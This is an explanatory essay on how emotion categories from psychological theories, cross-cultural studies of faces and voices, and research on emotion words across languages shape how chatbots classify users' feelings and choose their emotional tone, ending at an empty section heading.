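# Whose emotion categories shape how chatbots detect and display feelings

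## What is an emotion category, and where does a chatbot use one?

An emotion category is a named kind of feeling, such as anger, fear or shame, under which people group many different episodes. A driver who shouts at another car and a tenant who reads an eviction notice in silence behave differently, but English speakers may call both angry. Chatbots rely on these categories to respond to a user's mood and to sound sympathetic, cheerful or sorry. The categories come from particular psychological theories and languages, and from the people companies hire to label text and rate replies. Researchers dispute whether they hold for everyone. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, wrote that after about 150 years of work scientists agree on little except that emotions deserve study.

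Suppose a student types to a chatbot, "I failed the exam. I cannot face my parents." Many English speakers would probably say the student is ashamed. One common list of six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) doesn't include shame, so a program limited to that list would have to label the message as something else, most likely sadness or fear.

### Episodes, words, expressions and judgements

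An emotional episode happens in a person. *Understanding the Relationship Between the Big Five Personality Traits*, a review of personality and emotion, lists five components that usually change together: an evaluation of the situation, a subjective feeling, an urge to act, a bodily reaction and outward behaviour. In the student's case, these might be the thought of disappointed parents, a sinking feeling, a wish to hide, a hot face and a lowered head. Episodes may be short. Some of the psychologist Paul Ekman's subjects reported one emotion lasting 15 or 20 minutes, but he saw several separate expressions of it on the videotapes. In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) took this to mean that people add up a series of brief episodes when they describe how they felt. A typed message about a feeling is also such a description, so it can combine several episodes.

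Barrett and Lida complain that scientists use the word "anger" both for one event in one person's life and for the whole group of such events. How people form the group depends on their purpose. In their example, a dandelion is food in a salad, a weed in the garden and a flower in a bouquet. The student's episode could be grouped with other cases of shame, other fears about home or other disappointments over school, and each grouping would capture something true about it.

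The expression is what other people can see, hear or read. People hide feelings, exaggerate them and sometimes invent them. Psychologists use the term display rules for a group's norms about which feelings its members may show, to whom and how strongly. Scherer (2010), in *Theoretical approaches to the study of emotion in humans and machines*, distinguished "push" effects, in which a bodily reaction drives the expression out, from "pull" effects, in which a person shapes the expression towards what the culture approves or the situation rewards. In a text chat, the words are nearly the only evidence of a feeling, and the student's two sentences contain no emotion word.

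The felt emotion is what a person experiences, and the perceived emotion is what an observer concludes from that person's expression. In Scherer's account, a state produces measurable cues, which may weaken or become distorted on the way to the observer. The observer forms an impression of the cues and infers a state from it, drawing on remembered links between cues and feelings. The inference matches the felt emotion only if nothing goes wrong at any step, which Scherer thought would seldom happen. He therefore proposed measuring skill at recognising emotion by agreement with good judges, such as the best quarter of the population, rather than with the sender's true state. This is a sensible approach to a hard problem, but it means that a program can score well by agreeing with observers who are mistaken.

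### Four accounts of what the categories are

A label set is the fixed list of emotion categories that a person or program can choose from. Four families of theory lead to different expectations about such lists. According to the review *Affective Computing in Serious Games for Physical Rehabilitation*, most models in affective computing (the branch of computing that deals with emotion) come from two of these families, basic emotions and the scales of valence and arousal.

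According to basic emotion theory, a few emotions are innate, distinct and recognisable in all cultures. Ekman argued that each evolved to deal with a recurring task of life, and he discussed six in detail: anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise. He treated each as a family, so annoyance, fury and resentment are all variations on anger. He and Wallace Friesen described more than 60 facial expressions of anger that share features such as lowered brows and tightened lips. If this is right, a short label set can work for everybody, because finer words name variations within a family and the borders between families are sharp. Ekman did not regard the six as complete, so a developer who treats them as a closed list is stricter than he was. He suggested that shame, contempt, guilt, embarrassment and awe might also be basic, and left the final number to research.

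Valence and arousal are two scales for describing feelings, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to activated. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle with these scales as its axes, placing pleasure at 0 degrees, arousal at 90, displeasure at 180 and sleepiness at 270. On a circle of radius 1, a feeling at angle θ has valence cos θ and arousal sin θ, so "excited", which Russell placed at 48.6 degrees, scores about 0.66 for valence and 0.75 for arousal. He based the positions on how 36 students at the University of British Columbia sorted 28 English words, which did not include shame, into eight groups. When the students disagreed, they tended to choose neighbouring groups. For example, 21 put "happy" under pleasure and 8 put it under excitement, the next group along. Russell concluded that emotion words have no sharp boundaries.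 On this account, a label set is a rough division of a continuous space, and a program could store two numbers and choose a label later. But "afraid" and "angry" lie almost side by side on Russell's circle, so the two numbers would barely distinguish a frightened user from an angry one, even though they need different replies.

Appraisal theories start from a person's evaluation of an event. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context* (West, Mulligan and Lindquist, 2026) summarises them as holding that sadness follows from the judgement that something important is lost and encourages passivity, while fear follows from the judgement that the situation is dangerous and encourages avoidance. *Evidence of emotion-antecedent appraisal checks in electroencephalography and facial electromyography* sets out Scherer's version, which has four checks in a fixed order: does the event matter to me, what will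 follow from it, can I cope, and how does it fit with my idea of myself and the norms I have absorbed? The exam matters, the parents will find out, the student doubts being able to cope ("I cannot face"), and shame comes in at the fourth check. Scherer assumed that there are as many emotional states as there are patterns of answers. A few patterns, such as those for loss or a blocked goal, recur so often that languages have names for them. If so, a set of labels would cover the common patterns and miss the rest, and software might do better to record the answers as well as a name.

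According to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes each emotional episode from bodily feeling and learned concepts, so emotion categories vary with culture. West and colleagues explain that the brain constantly predicts what its sensations mean, drawing on past experience and the emotion concepts of the surrounding culture. Two episodes of anger may therefore have no bodily pattern in common. On this theory, observers also make a "best guess" about another person's emotion from all the information they have, as *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* puts it. If Barrett is right, a label set reflects the concepts of whoever wrote it, and should fit people who learned the same concepts better than it fits others. The student might be making an episode of shame, or of a feeling that English has no single word for.

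Emotion scientists disagree about whether these accounts can be combined. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, an article in defence of Barrett's view, describes it and basic emotion theory as "intrinsically irreconcilable". *Beyond Right and Wrong Fostering Connection in Emotion Theory Debates* (2025) argues instead that the two address different features of emotion and can complement each other. Experiments that compare how people in different cultures interpret faces and voices are relevant to this dispute. Developers who apply one fixed list of emotion categories to users worldwide have in practice taken a side, because they are treating the list as valid for everyone.

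### Where the categories enter a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that developers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. To predict well, it has to capture many patterns in the text, including how people write about feelings. At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or keep to one manner. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They typically show the model examples of good replies, then score replies that it writes itself. Because people cannot score millions of replies by hand, developers often collect human comparisons between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a message and a reply and returns a number. Further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The character that the assistant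 presents, including its emotional manner, is called its persona. Companies form it through post-training and through written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

Emotion categories are most visible where software has to detect the user's state. An emotion classifier is a program that assigns emotion labels to text, voice or images. Developers usually build one from examples that people have labelled. A common design returns a score for each label, with the scores adding up to 1. For the student's message, a six-label classifier might return 0.5 for sadness, 0.4 for fear and 0.1 for everything else (the figures are invented). Shame cannot receive even a low score, because it is not on the list and the full 1 is divided among the six labels that are. A chatbot without a separate classifier can respond directly to the words, and it may well use the word "ashamed",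 since its training text contains it. The fixed list matters when a developer uses one to classify the message before the chatbot replies, or to test the replies afterwards.

The label can change the reply the student gets. If the system detects sadness, it will probably console the student for a loss and may suggest leaning on close family, the people the student cannot face. If it detects fear, it might treat the parents as a threat, ask whether the student is safe at home and offer to plan the conversation. A reply based on shame would address the student's standing with the parents. It might separate the failed exam from the student's worth as a person and help the student find words for telling the parents. Any of the three labels could be right. Some students do face violence over a bad result, and for them the system needs to recognise fear.

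Emotion categories also come in when people or models score replies. Suppose a company asks raters to choose the reply that better recognises the user's emotion, using a form with the same six names. A rater who has ticked "sadness" has a reason to prefer a reply that starts by saying how sad this must be. The reward model learns that preference from thousands of such choices and applies it to messages that no rater has seen. Even without a form, raters bring their own ideas of what a caring answer sounds like. This influence is harder to spot than a classifier's because training leaves a tendency to answer in a certain way, without a list of categories to inspect.

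Developers also have to decide which feeling the assistant shows, because the user's emotion doesn't determine it. The assistant could answer the student with sorrow, bright encouragement or a level, practical tone. Scherer discussed this choice for what he called service robots, which might show regret when they have to refuse a request, or take a soothing attitude towards someone they have classified as sad. He wrote that such a machine needs to recognise and display emotion but needs no emotions of its own. No bodily reaction lies behind its expressions, so they are all "pull" and can only follow templates of what is socially desirable. To design the templates, engineers would need data from different cultures and subcultures on what people expect in each situation, and in 2010 he found that hardly any such research existed. A burst of sympathy that comforts one student could embarrass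 another whose family mentions failure only briefly and in private.

### Why a category can suit one group and fail another

A chatbot can detect emotions better in some users than in others even if its designers favour no group and apply the same rule to everyone, because some cues are easier to read in some people. Ekman expected embarrassment to turn out to be a basic emotion with the blush as its signal, but said he did not know how visible a blush is on dark skin. If it is hard to see there, a camera system that looks for blushing will find embarrassment in some users and miss it in others. Written cues can also be harder to read for some users. "I cannot face my parents" suggests shame to a reader who knows what a failed exam means in that family, but may suggest little more than low spirits to a reader who does not.

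The list can also be used with people unlike those it came from. Russell's 28 words were English, and the students who sorted them attended one Canadian university, which was reasonable for his purpose. But an engineer who reuses such a list for users who speak another language also inherits its omissions.

Average accuracy tends to hide poor results for a smaller group that the label set does not suit. If a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of 900 messages from a group that the label set suits, and 40 per cent of 100 messages from a group that it does not, its overall accuracy is 76 per cent, which looks only slightly worse than its result for the larger group. Raising accuracy for the larger group by five percentage points adds 4.5 points to the overall figure, while the same gain for the smaller group adds 0.5. A team that works to raise the overall figure will therefore spend its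 effort on the users whom the system already serves best.

Even the 40 per cent may be too high, because human raters chose the labels that count as correct. If they had the same six labels as the classifier, they will have marked the student's message as sadness or fear. The test then counts the classifier as correct when it returns the same word, even if neither word fits.

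## Do people everywhere read the same emotions in faces and voices?

The case for a short list of universal emotions rests largely on photographs of faces. Ekman (1993) recalled that he and the psychologist Carroll Izard had separately found that literate people in East and West mostly agree on which emotion word fits which face. But a student in Tokyo, for example, could have learned what a scowl means from American films. To rule out that explanation, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen took such photographs in the late 1960s to the Fore, a people of Papua New Guinea who had met few outsiders and could not have learned the expressions from films.

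### Ekman and Friesen among the Fore

In an early round of the work, participants looked at a photograph and picked one of six words. Penn State's open textbook *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reproduces the results. The figures below are the percentages of participants who chose the word Ekman's team expected.

| Face | United States | Japan | Fore (tested in Pidgin) |
|---|---|---|---|
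| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 |

On every face, the Fore scored above the 17 per cent expected from random guessing, but on most faces they scored well below the Americans. Of the Fore who took the test in their own language instead of Pidgin, 56 per cent called the sad face angry.

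Ekman and Friesen then changed the task. In a study published in 1971, they read people a short story and asked them to point to the face that matched it. According to Pacific University's *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, 189 adults and 130 children took part. In the sadness story, a child has died. In the fear story, a man is alone and unarmed in his house with a wild pig in the doorway. Adults chose among three faces and mostly picked the expected one. Depending on the other faces shown, 86 to 100 per cent did so for happiness, 82 to 87 for anger and 69 to 87 for sadness.

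The adults did worse at identifying fear. When one of the other faces showed surprise, only 28 to 52 per cent chose the fearful one, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Ekman and Friesen conceded that the Fore had trouble telling fear from surprise, but replied that many people elsewhere do too. Children scored 88 to 100 per cent on the fear story, but they chose between only two faces, and the researchers never paired the fearful face with the surprised one.

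Ekman also tested whether Americans could recognise emotions in Fore faces. Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* shows a Fore man posing for four situations, such as the arrival of friends or the death of his child. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts that Americans recognised poses of this kind with high accuracy. This is good evidence that the two peoples share some ideas of what a sad or happy face looks like, but weaker evidence about the faces the Fore make when they aren't posing.

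### How a short list produces agreement

In a forced-choice task, participants have to pick one of the options they are given. Suppose 100 people see a gasping, wide-eyed face and can tell only that the person feels bad and is agitated. In their own words, they might write "upset", "in pain" or "about to shout". If they must instead choose from six words: happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad, they can rule out happy, surprised and sad and guess among the rest, so about 33 choose "afraid". That is about twice the 17 expected from guessing among all six, and a researcher using a statistical test would count it as recognition of fear. If the list has only happy, sad and afraid, all 100 choose "afraid", although they know no more about the face than before. Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues use this step from six words to three in *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*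 to explain how people could beat chance without recognising any particular emotion.

A story can also give away the answer. In the one about the pig, the man is described as afraid three times before anyone looks at a face.

Still, a short list of answers can't explain all the agreement. Penn State also reports a ten-country study, published by Ekman and colleagues in 1987, in which between 60 and 98 per cent of participants chose the expected word out of seven, far more than the third or so who would have got it by elimination. Izard found that people still agreed on most emotions when they used their own words. But Crivelli and colleagues point out that participants in cross-cultural studies were often college students, whose textbooks might have taught them the expected answers.

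The reliance on faces also affected which emotions researchers listed. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* notes that pride and shame show in the body but not in the face, and that researchers who looked only at faces often left them out. So a six-label classifier probably misses the ashamed student partly because shame doesn't show in the face, even though a typed message has no face to read. The same article argues that an emotion can have evolved without a universal facial expression. If so, evidence against universal facial expressions doesn't by itself refute the idea that emotions are innate.

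### The Himba and the Trobriand Islanders

In *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014) compared 54 people from two remote villages in Namibia with visitors to a science museum in Boston. The villagers were Himba, who herd goats and cattle. Instead of choosing emotions from a list, participants sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six African American people, each posing an angry, fearful, sad, disgusted, happy and neutral face. Half the participants sorted freely, while the other half heard six emotion words in their own language and were reminded of them as they sorted.

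The researchers then calculated which photographs people most often put together. Without the words, both groups tended to put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together. Only the Americans also kept the scowling faces separate. But even the Americans did not produce the six expected groups, because they mixed pouting faces with nose-wrinkling ones. They separated these two kinds only when they heard the words.

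The names people gave their piles differed more. Americans who sorted freely used an average of 4.5 emotion words each, and the Himba used 0.8. The Himba preferred to name actions, such as "laughing" or "looking at something". Emotion words were therefore not their usual way of describing a face, but this doesn't prove that they saw no feeling in the faces, since someone who calls a face "laughing" may well think the person is happy.

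The emotion words changed the sorting less than one might expect if they were the main source of agreement. Across both cultures, the consistency of the piles was 59 per cent with the words and 54 per cent without them, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Consistency differed more between the cultures, at 67 per cent for the Americans and 50 per cent for the Himba. Gendron and colleagues conclude that even translated emotion words bring partly different faces to mind in the two cultures. The wide-eyed pile is awkward for their account because basic emotion theory predicts it. They suggest that the Himba may have noticed only how agitated those faces looked, but the set contained no surprised faces to test this.

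In *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked 36 adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea to point to the face of someone who felt a given emotion, or to a card meaning that the right face was missing. All 36 chose the smile for happiness, but for anger only 6 per cent chose the scowl, while 56 per cent chose the gasping face that people in Western samples call fearful. Another 36 adolescents heard social motives instead of emotions, and 69 per cent of them picked the gasping face for threat.

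The team had not expected this, so it ran a second study with 58 other Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards, all aged 13 to 17. It asked them which of four faces belonged to a person about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78 per cent chose the gasping face and 16 per cent the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl, at 47 per cent.

The gasping face can also mean fear to Trobrianders, since 39 per cent of the first group chose it for that emotion. Fear and anger are close neighbours on Russell's circle, and Crivelli and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead people to mix them up. But the difference matters a great deal in practice, because software that labels a gasping man "afraid" might offer him reassurance when the people around him would back away.

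The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. In the other Trobriand study, *Reading Emotions From Faces*, Crivelli and colleagues tested 68 children and adolescents, and only 58 per cent matched the smile to happiness, compared with 100 per cent in the gasping-face study. Suttie (2017) reported that the psychologist Sauter worried Crivelli's results might be inconsistent with one another, and the smile figures support that concern. But the contrast with Spain is too large to dismiss for that reason. Spanish children gave the expected answer on 83 to 100 per cent of trials, while Trobrianders did so on 7 to 46 per cent for emotions other than happiness. On Matemo Island in Mozambique, the figure for those emotions was 22 to 53 per cent. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also reports little evidence of universal emotion perception, from two studies in northern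 Tanzania.

Part of the dispute is over how many people must recognise an emotion for it to count as universal. In a Burkina Faso study by the psychologist Jessica Tracy, who defends universality, 84 per cent of people recognised happiness, 33 per cent anger and 30 per cent fear, according to figures given by Crivelli and colleagues. Guessing would have given 12.5 per cent. All three emotions pass if universality means beating chance, but only happiness meets the standard of 70 to 90 per cent that two other psychologists had suggested. A developer needs the stricter standard, because a label that is right a third of the time is a poor basis for choosing a reply.

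### People read their own group better

Most chatbot users live in societies with far more outside contact than these villages. For them, the best summary is still *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 87 articles, according to the magazine In-Mind. People recognised emotions across cultures at better than chance, but they were more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. Researchers call this the in-group advantage. It was smaller between groups that had more contact, measured by such things as physical distance and telephone traffic.

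One explanation is that expressions vary like dialects. Members of a group develop small habits in how they smile or frown, and outsiders understand most of the expression but miss some of the detail. The advantage could also come partly from the test materials, if one group's photographs are clearer than another's. Gendron and colleagues note that nearly all the pooled studies used forced choice, in which people pick an emotion from a short list, so the meta-analysis could not compare that method with others. Its finding of universal recognition therefore has the same weakness as the forced-choice method.

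Elfenbein and Ambady also found that members of majority groups were worse at judging the emotions of minorities than minorities were at judging theirs. A company that recruits its raters mainly from the majority should therefore expect more labelling errors for minority users.

Research on voices has produced similar results. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein) pooled 37 studies, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44, and again found above-chance recognition and an in-group advantage. Two studies of the Himba disagree. Sauter and colleagues concluded in 2010 that Himba and British listeners recognise the same emotions in wordless sounds such as laughs and screams. *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) reached the opposite conclusion using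 a different test. According to Penn State, listeners in that study heard sounds made by English speakers and had to name the emotion themselves, without a list of options. For voices, as for faces, the answer depends partly on whether the experimenter supplies the categories.

### Six million videos and the people who labelled them

Alan Cowen, then a visiting researcher at Google, and his colleagues tried to avoid posed photographs. Their study appeared in *Nature*, and *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how it worked. One neural network scored the faces in six million public videos from 144 countries for 16 kinds of expression, such as awe or triumph. Other networks identified each video's subject, such as a wedding or a sporting event. The team calculated how strongly each expression was associated with each kind of event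 in 12 world regions, and compared the results. About 70 per cent of the associations were shared. For instance, expressions that the network labelled awe appeared with fireworks around the world. Neighbouring regions generally resembled each other more than distant ones did.

The network used to study expressions in 144 countries learned what each expression looks like from raters in one country, India. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* reports that these English-speaking raters supplied 273,599 ratings of 186,744 short clips. Cowen and Prasad say that the raters had no training, examples or definitions, because the team wanted an average person's judgement. The raters chose from 28 categories, and the study kept the 16 on which the network did best.

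Lisa Feldman Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the study for *Nature*, objected to the ratings. She told *Scientific American* that all the raters came from one culture and had to use emotion words such as "anger" instead of describing movements, such as "scowl". A network that learns from their labels also learns their beliefs about faces. In her own essay for *Scientific American*, "Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions", she added that nobody could check what the people in the videos felt.

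Cowen agreed with her about feelings. He said the team did not know what anyone in the videos felt and was not claiming to infer it, and that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a better feeling in one culture than in another. On the labels, Cowen and Prasad reported that the network performed equally well across demographic groups on a separate set of images. But those images had similar labels, so the check would miss any bias the two sets shared.

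Barrett's objection weakens the case for the names more than the case for the pattern. If the label "awe" were replaced with "pattern 7", pattern 7 would still go with fireworks in region after region. It is hard to see how the beliefs of raters in India could have produced that. Those beliefs could, however, have limited which expressions the network was able to detect. If people somewhere make a distinctive face that the list has no word for, the network had no label for it, and the 70 per cent leaves it out. The study also can't separate inherited expressions from learned ones, because the videos come from people who film their lives and post them publicly, and many of them watch each other's videos.

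Cowen's later work partly addresses the criticism. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Cowen co-wrote, acknowledges that earlier networks learned from ratings in a single culture and captured less than half of the variation in expressions even there. For the new study, the researchers recruited 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants photographed themselves imitating faces from a pool of 4,659 images and rated what each face expressed on 48 terms, in Chinese, Amharic, Spanish or English. The researchers trained a network on the ratings without telling it which words were translations of each other, so it could have found that a face called "joy" in one country was "sadness" in another.

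The study found strong evidence of universality for 21 of 28 distinct dimensions of expression. Twelve English terms, including "anger", "boredom" and "triumph", matched their closest translations in all six countries. Other terms shifted slightly, so that faces that meant "contemplation" in some countries meant "doubt" in others.

Participants had 48 terms to choose from, so simple elimination cannot explain much of their agreement. This weakens the short-list objection for people like them, but they all had webcams and internet access, and those in three of the six countries gave their ratings in English. The findings do not affect the Himba and Trobriand results.

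### What a face can tell an observer

It helps to separate three claims: that people make similar expressions in similar situations, that observers agree on what to call those expressions, and that a face reveals what the person feels.

The video study supports the claim about situations fairly well, at least for people who appear in online videos and for the 16 expressions it measured. There is little evidence from isolated societies, because most of the field studies asked people to judge faces and did not record the faces people made. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the long dominance of basic emotion theory may have led researchers to focus on how people read facial expressions rather than how they produce them. Research on how people express emotion with their voices is at least as scarce, and *Vocal communication across cultures* finds almost no close work on how cultures differ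 in the sounds they make.

People who share schooling and media agree strongly on the names of emotions, and Brooks and colleagues have extended this finding well beyond six emotion words. The case for agreement among all human beings is weak. The smile comes closest, but agreement on it was below 60 per cent in two of the small societies. Agreement on anger, disgust and sadness was much lower in the remote samples. This is a problem for developers because confusing anger with fear will usually do more harm than missing a smile.

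The claim that a face reveals a feeling has the least support, but companies have built products on it. In 2018 Microsoft's website advertised software that scored faces for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and described these emotions as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) quoted that passage in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the research. They asked whether people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face (reliability), whether the face appears only with that emotion (specificity), and whether both hold across situations and cultures (generalizability). They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the links are weak and the same face often accompanies a different emotion or none.

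According to Barrett's essay, people in urban cultures scowl in only about 35 per cent of episodes of anger. Suppose someone is angry in 10 moments out of 100 and also scowls in 10 per cent of the other 90, when concentrating or squinting at the sun (these two figures are hypothetical). That makes 3.5 angry scowls and 9 others. A program that labels every scowl as anger would mislabel 72 per cent of the scowls and miss nearly two-thirds of the anger.

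Basic emotion theorists accept that faces vary, and they attribute much of the variation to display rules and self-control, which alter the expression that would otherwise appear. That may be right, but software can only analyze the altered expression. Even professional actors, whose job is to make feelings visible, varied a great deal. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. The actors made moderately reliable and specific faces only for fear, happiness and surprise.

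The most favourable recent evidence for shared emotional expressions comes from averaging many people's reactions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) recorded the faces of people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 emotional videos. The researchers could use viewers' combined reactions to a video to predict very accurately how they felt on average. However, individual expressions varied widely, and many of those in Japan were subtler. Averaging removes much of this variation, but an assistant with a camera usually has only one person's reactions to work from.

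## Do languages and cultures sort and value feelings in the same way?

Most people type to chatbots, so differences between languages affect these programs more than differences in how people read faces. A company that wants one set of labels for all its users can easily have its English emotion words translated into Persian or Japanese, since dictionaries list equivalents for nearly all of them. It is harder to find out whether speakers of each language apply those words to the same experiences. People who agree on the name of a feeling may also disagree about whether it is good to have or proper to show.

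### One word for two feelings

Linguists say that a language colexifies two concepts when its speakers use one word for both. As *From Text to Thought* explains, English "funny" means both humorous and odd, and Russian *ruka* means both arm and hand. Colexification often happens when speakers find two concepts alike, so researchers can use it as a rough measure of how close the concepts are in meaning. Persian *ænduh* covers grief and regret. In a dialect of Dargwa, a language of Dagestan in southern Russia, *dard* covers grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, while Dargwa speakers may think of it as closer to anxiety.

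Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, searched word lists from 2,474 languages for words that name more than one emotion concept. They drew a network of 24 emotion concepts for each of 20 language families. They joined two concepts with a line if a language in the family used one word for both, and made the line heavier if more languages did so. An algorithm then grouped concepts that had many lines between them and few to the rest.

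To compare two families, the researchers used a score called the adjusted Rand index. There are 276 possible pairs among 24 concepts. Two families agree on a pair if both put it in one cluster or both keep it apart. Some agreement will happen by luck, so the formula removes it:

adjusted index = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (full agreement − agreement expected by luck)

A score of 1 means identical clusters, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For example, if two families would agree on 60 per cent of pairs by chance and actually agree on 64 per cent, the score is 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 0.1.

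The average similarity score across all pairs of language families was 0.09. That exaggerates the variation, because a family with few recorded colexifications has many concepts with no links, which lowers the score. When the researchers kept only the clusters that resembled each other more than chance would predict, the average rose to 0.22. For comparison, colour words scored 0.35 and 0.41 on the same two tests, so colour terms also differ a good deal between languages, but less than emotion terms do.

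Anxiety, for example, was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai family, which includes Thai, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Anger was linked to envy in the Nakh-Daghestanian languages of the Caucasus, and to "hate", "bad" and "proud" in the Austronesian family, which includes Malay and Tagalog. A classifier with the label "anxiety" could therefore pick out messages expressing different feelings in different languages, even if the label were translated well.

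Language families that were closer together geographically had more similar clusters, as one would expect if people borrow words from neighbours or inherit them from common ancestors. But the correlation between distance and similarity was only −0.26, so distance accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. In *Mapping words reveals emotional diversity*, a commentary on the study, Majid suggests that even some of this could come from how linguists work. Those who work in the same region often collect words through the same intermediary language and share translation habits, which could make neighbouring languages look more alike than they are.

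A different method gave a similar result. *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (2020) measured how far apart languages are in their emotion words without using colexification, and linked each language to its two nearest neighbours. Of these links, 76 per cent joined languages from the same cultural area, compared with 59 per cent of links based on grammatical distance. This makes it less likely that Jackson's regional pattern is only a product of the word lists.

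The figure of 2,474 languages probably counts many dialects separately. *Lexibank, a public repository of standardized wordlists* presents a later collection that kept only entries with at least 250 usable concepts. Its 1,806 varieties of speech represent 1,114 distinct languages, which is still far more than any study of faces has covered.

### What the languages have in common

Jackson and colleagues also tested which qualities of emotions best predict the clusters. They had 200 people online rate the emotion concepts on six scales, then measured how much worse a statistical model predicted the clusters without each scale. Removing valence (pleasant to unpleasant) worsened the fit by an average of 324 points, and removing arousal (calm to activated) worsened it by 209. Removing any other scale worsened it by no more than 36 points. Valence mattered most in 13 of the 19 language families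 they could test, and arousal in the other six. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings seldom shared a cluster, although some Austronesian languages use one word for pity and love.

In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that the concepts with the strongest links to others were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". "Good" and "bad" are just judgements of valence. The inclusion of "want" also shows how broadly such studies define an emotion, since few people would say "want" when asked how they feel.

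These results fit Russell's circle of feelings well, but the same 200 raters supplied the scores for every language family, so the study can't show whether Austronesian speakers who use one word for pity and love find pity pleasant. *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean* tested speakers directly, by having Japanese and Korean participants sort emotion words by similarity, and its results were less tidy. Valence was again the most important dimension, but participants varied a lot in how much they used arousal, and describing the sorting required a third dimension, social engagement. The closest dimension in Jackson's study, sociality, had ranked last of the six dimensions.

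*Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions* also found an unexpected result for arousal. The researchers expected students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands to agree on how activated each emotion was, but found considerable differences. So valence seems the safest dimension to carry from one language to another, and arousal somewhat less safe.

### Feelings without an English name

Translation is hardest when English has no word for a feeling. The Baining of Papua New Guinea feel *awumbuk* when overnight guests leave. According to Majid, it lasts about three days and leaves the hosts listless, unable to wake in the morning or get through ordinary tasks. An English label set would probably reduce it to sadness or tiredness and leave out the guests' departure, which is central to the feeling.

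*The relational ground of emotion*, a critique of Western emotion theories, gives two African examples. Speakers of isiXhosa in South Africa use *umbilini* for an unease felt in the internal organs that is also a form of knowledge. Neither "anxiety" nor "intuition" translates it fully, because the first treats the unease as a symptom and the second leaves out the bodily feeling. Among the Borana Oromo of Ethiopia and Kenya, *safuu* is a norm that governs relations between people, God and nature. The nearest English word is "shame", but *safuu* is a moral rule and a spiritual matter as well as a feeling. The reasonable objection that *safuu* isn't an emotion word relies on the English habit of keeping feelings and rules apart.

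In *Imprisoned in English*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka describes the hazards of using English as a default language. A researcher who asks whether the Borana feel shame is using the English concept to decide what counts as a yes. Majid finds a related problem in the colexification study, which assumes that grief and regret are separate concepts everywhere and that Persian speakers use one word for both. Perhaps Persian speakers have a single concept that English speakers split in two, just as some languages have one colour term for everything from green to blue. If so, the network is comparing English concepts across the world's languages.

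People may have a feeling even when they lack a word for it. English speakers presumably enjoyed other people's misfortunes before they borrowed "schadenfreude" from German. Majid describes an elephant prodding her dead calf as if to wake it, which looks like grief, though elephants have no word for it. People can also distinguish things they describe with the same word, as English speakers do when they call both a joke and a strange smell "funny."

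Experiments on whether words change feelings have had mixed results, and Majid cites some on each side. Jackson and colleagues say that speakers of different languages may experience emotions differently, but that their data can't confirm it. The evidence on words therefore doesn't decide between basic emotion theory and constructed emotion theory. Ekman's followers can say that people everywhere feel the same few emotions but divide them up differently in speech. Barrett's followers can reply that a person may learn an emotion concept without having a single word for it.

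The reply is less reassuring for developers whose classifiers must choose from a fixed list of emotions. A Baining host who feels awumbuk can describe it in a few sentences, and a reader who has never heard the word may understand, but such a classifier can't pass that description on.

### What people want to feel

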